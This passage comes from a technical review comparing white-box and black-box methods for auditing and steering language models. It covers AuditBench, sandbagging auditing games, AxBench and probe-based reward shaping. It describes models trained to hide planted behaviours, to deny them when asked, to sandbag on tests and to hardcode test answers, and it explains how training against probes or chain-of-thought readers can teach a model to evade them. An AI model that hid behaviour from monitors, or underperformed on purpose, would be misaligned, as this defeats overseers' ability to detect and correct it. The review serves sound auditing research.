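A model rewarded on a probe's score may learn to improve the score while keeping the behaviour. For example, a flattery probe might read an activation h₂ that accompanies the activation causing the flattery but does not cause flattery itself, as with the earlier probe for "No". If the developer penalises h₂ and differentiates through the probe, gradient descent can set h₂ to zero. The chatbot then flatters as before, but the probe no longer detects it.

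How strong this pressure is depends on how the training uses the score. If the reward R comes from the activations of the model in training, it depends on the weights θ as well as on the answer y, and the exact gradient of the average reward has two parts:

average of R(y, θ) · ∇log π(y) + average of ∇R(y, θ).

When a probe's score is used as the reward, the gradient has two parts. The first favours answers that score well. The second changes the activations that the probe reads, whatever the answer. Ordinary policy-gradient software computes only the first, so it doesn't directly train the model to change its activations so that the probe fails. The model can still learn wording that the probe misjudges. Training with a loss on activations, such as the one in BLOCK-EM, does differentiate through them, which may be part of why misalignment there emerged by another route.

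In their work on refusals, Bhalla and colleagues computed every score once, before training, from a frozen copy of the model, so the second part is zero. DPO also trains on existing replies, so the model doesn't generate new wording for the probe to score. The remaining risk is that the probe was wrong from the start. For example, a probe for bold text might respond to formatting in general.

Even when the training succeeds, a developer who trains against her only flattery probe can no longer treat a low reading as independent evidence that the flattery is gone.

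### Is a chain of thought inside or outside?

The published access schemes disagree about whether a model's chain of thought is black-box or grey-box, and both sides have a case. If x is the prompt, c the chain of thought and y the answer, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | x, c),

summed over all the chains that the model might write. A customer who receives only y is in the position of Ashby's engineer, and c is a hidden variable inside the box. An evaluator who receives c as well, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, can treat it as one more output.

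Reading the chain is black-box by the representation criterion, whoever does it, because the chain consists of tokens. But these tokens also go back into the model as input, so they can affect its answer, and an overseer can test whether they do without seeing any activations. Suppose the chatbot writes "the patient is annoyed, so agreeing is best" 60% of the time, and gives in in 90% of those cases. The rest of the time it writes "fainting needs an examination" and gives in in 10% of cases, which makes 58% overall. The overseer then inserts the second sentence every time. If the rate falls to 10%, the chain affects the answer. If it stays near 58%, the answer is produced some other way.

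To meet the interpretability criterion, a chain of thought must also mean what it appears to mean, and a chain can affect the answer without doing so. Someone who reads "the patient is annoyed" and concludes that annoyance caused the bad advice is assuming that the sentence accurately describes the computation. Like an activation oracle's answer, a chain of thought is easy to read and hard to verify. Its advantage is that the model uses it, whereas the oracle's answer plays no part in what the model does.

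Training on the chain of thought creates the same problem as training on a probe. If a reviewer rewards the chatbot for never mentioning in its chain of thought that it wants to please the patient, it can earn the reward by leaving that out while still giving in to the patient.

### The four questions, method by method

In the table, "full access" means access to weights, activations and gradients. The developer needs the access unless the table names someone else.

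| Method | What access does it need? | How does someone compute the change or finding? | What does it read and alter? | What has to be true about the meaning of internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Full access | Gradient descent on a loss that compares activations | Reads activations, alters weights | Nothing |
| Latent adversarial training | Full access | A search for harmful shifts, then gradient descent against them | Alters activations during training, and weights | Nothing |
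| BLOCK-EM | Full access and a sparse autoencoder | Steering tests choose features, then gradient descent with a penalty on them | Reads features, alters weights | No label has to be right, but the features have to drive the misbehaviour |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Full access | Gradient descent with some directions removed | Reads activations to find the directions, alters activations during training, and weights | The directions have to carry the unwanted concept and little else |
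| Gradient routing | Weights and gradients | Gradient descent with a mask for each example | Alters only the weights that the mask allows | The chosen weights have to hold the unwanted ability, and no others may |
| Preventative steering | Full access | An average difference in activations, then gradient descent | Reads activations to find the vector, alters activations during training, and weights | The vector has to promote the trait, which steering can test |
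| Reward shaping with a probe or feature | Full access | A score from activations, then gradient descent on the corrected reward | Reads activations, alters weights | The score has to track the concept, and go on tracking it if the model in training supplies the activations |
| Data filtering | As for fine-tuning, plus activations if a probe does the scoring | A word search or a probe picks what to drop, then ordinary fine-tuning | Reads text or activations, alters the data and then the weights | Nothing for a word search; a probe has to track the concept |
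| Inoculation prompting | A customer only has to upload examples; the provider needs full access | Gradient descent on examples with an added instruction | Reads and alters text, then alters weights | Nothing |
| Inoculation adapters | Full access | Gradient descent on a LoRA for the trait, then on a second one for the task | Alters weights, and discards the first LoRA | Nothing |
| Reading the chain of thought | An overseer needs the unedited text | A person or another model reads it | Reads text, alters nothing | The words have to describe the computation, if the reader treats them as an explanation |

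## What experiments comparing the two classes show

Researchers have compared white-box and black-box methods for finding hidden problems in a model and for changing how a model behaves. Methods labelled black-box have usually done better at both. But each team defined the two classes in its own way, and most of the experiments varied several things besides access to the model's internals.

### AuditBench

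The largest comparison of auditing tools is *AuditBench* (February 2026). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the team trained some not to, using supervised fine-tuning on conversations that didn't reveal the behaviour. It trained the others with KTO, which learns from both good and bad examples and so also penalised confessions, and these models confessed less.

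The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if a classifier judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

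Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. Prefilling lets the agent write the start of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. Each tool also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time and the agent sees all the results. The agent can give the second model a hint to guide the prompts.

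The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering vector, and the logit lens, which decodes activations from a middle layer into next-word predictions as if they came from the final layer.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | 51.6% |
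| User sampling with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The results for the white-box tools depended heavily on how the models were made:

| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confession with | Chat alone | Average of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | About 34% | About 34% |
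| Documents | KTO | | 3.5 points below chat |
| Conversations | KTO | | 3.8 points below chat |

Each row covers 14 models, so the white-box tools average about 35% overall, the same as chat alone. Leaving out honesty steering raises the white-box average to about 39%.

White-box tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent worked this out in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but also in 15 with scaffolded prefilling. (This was one of 12 models that the team had used to develop its tools, so the rates may be a little flattering.)

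In another case, the models gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent notice. The agent did notice with text from scaffolded user sampling, which made the models write messages from imaginary users who claimed to be from Anthropic. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### What the headline contrast mixes together

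In AuditBench, black-box tools with scaffolding outperformed white-box tools, 58% to about 35%. Without scaffolding, the black-box tools did no better than chat. The scaffolding added roughly 17 to 23 points without giving the agent any new access to the model.

The white-box tools had less help of this kind. Language models filtered the output of the sparse autoencoder, but nobody wrote new prompts for it. The sparse autoencoder, activation oracle and logit lens tools took no input from the agent and analysed the same 50 generic prompts every time. If a behaviour appears only when someone mentions a particular law, the activations on those prompts may contain little sign of it. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens also excluded tool output, so one scaffolded call could give the agent 100 answers of up to 128 tokens each while using almost none of the limit.

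The results also depended on the investigator's skill. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. For this model, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have gained more from the same feature, and might also have needed less scaffolding.

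Honesty steering failed for a different reason. Steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The vector came from a contrast between honest and dishonest answers, but it didn't reliably make the models answer honestly.

How the target models were trained affected text-based tools too. On models trained with documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time after supervised fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained with conversations. The difference is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when given raw text to continue. Few real models have been trained that way.

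AuditBench also gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so its results show which tool works best by itself. They don't show what access to activations adds to the best text-based tools, which an auditor negotiating for that access would want to know.

### Which labels AuditBench uses

Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool white-box if it inspects or modifies internal representations, which is the representation criterion. The access criterion sorts the tools into the same two groups, as long as the auditor fully controls the text the model receives.

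Ordinary chat users don't have that control. Chat services put markers around each message to show who is speaking, and the model answers as the assistant. An auditor has to write inside the assistant's turn for prefilling, open the user's turn and let the model fill it for user sampling, and leave the markers out for text completion. Anyone with the weights can do all three, but a customer can do them only if the provider allows it. Cywiński and colleagues call such options "non-standard affordances" and still count them as black-box. An auditor whose contract promised "black-box access" without further detail might be unable to use any of the three best tools in AuditBench.

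The contrast disappears under the optimisation criterion, since none of the tools differentiates through the model under investigation. It also mostly disappears under the interpretability criterion, because the agent used descriptions of activations as leads and then tested them by chatting with the model. A wrong description wasted some of the agent's time but didn't make the audit fail.

### Why narrow training favours tools that read activations

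AuditBench may still overstate what white-box tools can do on real models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model, and the version from before fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

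δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning).

The differences (δ) were related to baking even though the samples were not. Converting δ into likely words gave a list that included "Culinary" for one cake model. Adding δ to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request made it write about cake.

An agent with these results and five questions to the models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with text alone and 50 questions. Both agents could question the model from before and after fine-tuning, so having a model to compare with doesn't explain the difference.

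The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by shifting its activations towards cake all the time. Suppose the ideal shift is 1 on cake examples and 0 on everything else, and the training data contains n unrelated examples for each one about cake. The constant shift b that minimises the squared error

(1 − b)² + n · b²

is b = 1/(1 + n). With no unrelated examples it is 1, with equal numbers it is 0.5, and with ten times as many unrelated examples it is 0.09. A real model can also learn to shift its activations only when cake comes up, and unrelated examples give it a reason to.

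Mixing in ordinary text had this effect in the experiments. With equal amounts of ordinary and fine-tuning text, no agent scored above 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the agent identified only the general subject. The mixing also made some models learn the false facts less strongly. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after the broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

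For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep a secret word without mixing unrelated conversations into the training data. White-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the word, so the team added ten times as much unrelated data.

In AuditBench, white-box tools helped most on models trained only on documents about the planted behaviour, as you would expect from overfitting. But after KTO, the tools had no advantage over chat on the same kind of model, so an easily readable trace doesn't by itself make white-box tools better than chat.

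### Smaller auditing experiments

Cywiński and colleagues gave a small language model one conversation with a secret-keeping model, plus the output of one tool, and asked it to guess the secret. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for two of the three secrets, the user's gender and an encoded instruction. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped less. A model that refuses to answer may not retrieve the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it. White-box tools were more useful on ordinary questions, where the model had to use the secret to answer.

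Their ranking mostly follows the representation criterion, but "fuzzing" fits it badly. This tool adds random noise to a model's activations, but its only output is the text the model then produces. Fuzzing achieved little by itself, but combining it with prefilling notably improved the results for the secret word, where prefilling alone did poorly. The combination requires white-box access to alter the activations, but only black-box access to read the results.

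*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods of describing how one model differs from another. Both start from the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. In the first, a language model reads the answers and lists the differences. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the answers, and software looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method reported that the newer version used more tables, while the second reported that it used more of the "|" and "-" characters that make up tables.

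Kempf and colleagues say both methods need only API access, so both are black-box by the access criterion. The second is white-box by the representation criterion, but the activations it reads come from the reader model, not from either of the models under study. A tie between the two methods is therefore not evidence about whether it helps to see inside the model being audited.

Neither method detected that a model secretly assumed its user was female, a behaviour taken from the work of Cywiński and colleagues. In their experiment, the guesser knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options. In the newer experiment, nobody told the auditor what to look for, and the assumption rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 prompts. The auditor's prior information could explain much of the difference between the two results.

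Researchers have also tested human auditors, in smaller numbers. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which three of four teams found a model's hidden goal of exploiting its reward system. Such games provide little statistical evidence because few teams take part and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

### When fine-tuning is the auditing tool

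In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team had to find those models. Reading transcripts and prompting worked badly because the first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker one. Probes on activations were more promising but raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits.

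Fine-tuning did best. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought back the full abilities of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so the second team still misclassified three of the five. (Models trained to hide their abilities may also be easier to restore than ones that hide them for reasons of their own.)

Taylor and colleagues treat training as a third class, separate from black-box methods and methods that use model internals. Their best method was a training method, so in a two-class comparison, the class that performs better depends on where training is placed. The method was white-box by the access and optimisation criteria, but black-box by the representation criterion because nobody examined the model's activations.

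AuditBench has the same problem now that researchers have tried training-based tools on it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA on several hundred fine-tuned models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached it to the AuditBench models. They report that the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the LoRA, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. Sheshadri and colleagues give 58.0% for their best tool, so the lead may be much smaller than six points. Either way, the top tool on AuditBench is now white-box by the access criterion and black-box by the representation criterion.

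Fine-tuning can also uncover behaviour that prompting misses. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. If the model already has the behaviour somewhere, that should be enough to bring it out. They measure

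R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the LoRA weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never produced. In a simpler test, this method distinguished models with a hidden behaviour from models without it, after ten prompting attacks had failed to. Bakman and colleagues' theorem allows for cases like these, in which models give the same answers but respond differently to an update.

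The method changes weights by gradient descent, but an auditor could use it through a fine-tuning service that let her limit the share of weights changed. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also requires the auditor to suspect a particular behaviour, which the AuditBench agent didn't have to do.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

For methods that change behaviour, the usual reference is a benchmark from January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two Gemma models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and writing fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

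3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets 1.5.

Another test measured how well each method detects a concept in a passage. The metric is the probability that the method scores a passage containing the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The last three columns of the table apply the criteria from earlier sections.

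| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection | Needs weights or activations? | Differentiates through the model? | Reads or alters activations as such? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | No | No | No |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | | Yes | Yes | No |
| LoRA | 0.615 | | Yes | Yes | No |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
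| Average-difference vector | 0.239 | 0.942 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LoReFT trains a small module that edits activations, and ReFT-r1 trains one direction for steering and detection together.

Wu and colleagues compare "representation-based" methods with prompting and fine-tuning, and conclude that steering performs far worse. Prompting ranks first and is black-box by all four criteria, so relabelling the other methods can't change that result. The order below it is less secure because it depends on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it acts on activations. If it is counted as a representation method, the best representation method beats full fine-tuning, including on the smaller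 model alone, by about 0.71 to 0.68. If a representation method should also use activations to guide its search, LoReFT belongs with fine-tuning after all, because its training is guided only by outputs. By the optimisation criterion, white-box methods take second to fifth place and also last.

The trained vector came last, which is odd because trained vectors nearly matched weight updates in experiments by Xu and colleagues and did well at mathematics in experiments by Sinii and colleagues. Tasks and training set-ups differed across the experiments, so a low score for one version of a method is weak evidence about its whole class.

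The ranking is different for detection, where average-difference vectors, probes and ReFT-r1 score slightly higher than prompting. Prompting here means asking a separate language model to read the passage. The margin is only about 0.01, and a classifier that only counts words scores 0.914, so the test may have been too easy to distinguish between the better methods.

In the steering test, prompting got some help from another language model, which wrote the prompts. The steering methods also got help, because the researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose the one that worked best on half of the instructions. The task also suits prompting, because developers train chat models to do what a prompt asks. Getting a model to mention a bridge is very different from getting the medical chatbot to keep to its advice when a patient argues.

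### Later comparisons of steering

Later work has narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench's test of sparse autoencoders was unfair because the features were poorly labeled. They matched features to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. These features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

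This is good evidence that labels matter for a method that chooses features by label, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders now perform as well as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also improved on the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

Prompting, like steering, changes a model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that prompts change activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas common steering methods don't follow this pattern. They trained small models to imitate a prompt's effect by choosing a steering strength for each token, and this method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. So some of steering's poor record probably comes from adding the same vector at every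 token, not from working on activations.

The ranking also depends on how specific the goal is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), prompting performed better overall, but steering matched or beat it at the broadest of three levels of behaviour. Steering fell further behind as the requests became more specific. AxBench tests quite specific concepts, which may explain part of prompting's lead there.

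Some comparisons use different models for different methods. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers 50 behaviours, using GPT-4 for prompting and Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning. A difference in results between prompting and steering could come from the method or from GPT-4 being a much more capable model.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether access to activations would help it audit a medical chatbot. A fair test would need several versions of the chatbot, made in more than one way and with plenty of unrelated training data. Some versions should have no planted flaw, so that the test can show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a flaw in a harmless model. AuditBench's success rate doesn't show this, because every model in it has something to find and the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

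A comparison should use the same investigator, time, computing budget and prior information about the flaw for every tool. Researchers should also put equal effort into developing each tool, using different models from those in the final test. Effort is the hardest of these to equalise because a team usually knows one kind of tool better than the others.

Access and scaffolding then have to vary separately. The AuditBench results fill three of the four cells that this requires:

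| | Agent writes its own prompts, or none | Second model writes many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 34.5–35.5% | 51.6–58.0% |
| Text and activations | About 35% on average | Not tested |

The missing experiment would let the agent choose which conversations to analyse, have a second model write 100 of them, and return both the answers and a reading of the activations. If the agent's success rate exceeded 58% with the same budget, that would be fairly good evidence that internal access helps. If not, the hospital could reasonably spend its money on better prompts, at least for flaws that show up in what the chatbot writes.

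To compare methods that change behaviour, researchers have to use the same model, training examples and target behaviour, and put the same effort into tuning each method's settings. The scores should include side effects, since a strong steering vector or heavy fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that a test of one behaviour misses. Researchers should also list what each method read, altered and computed gradients through, so that readers who define white-box and black-box differently can regroup the results.
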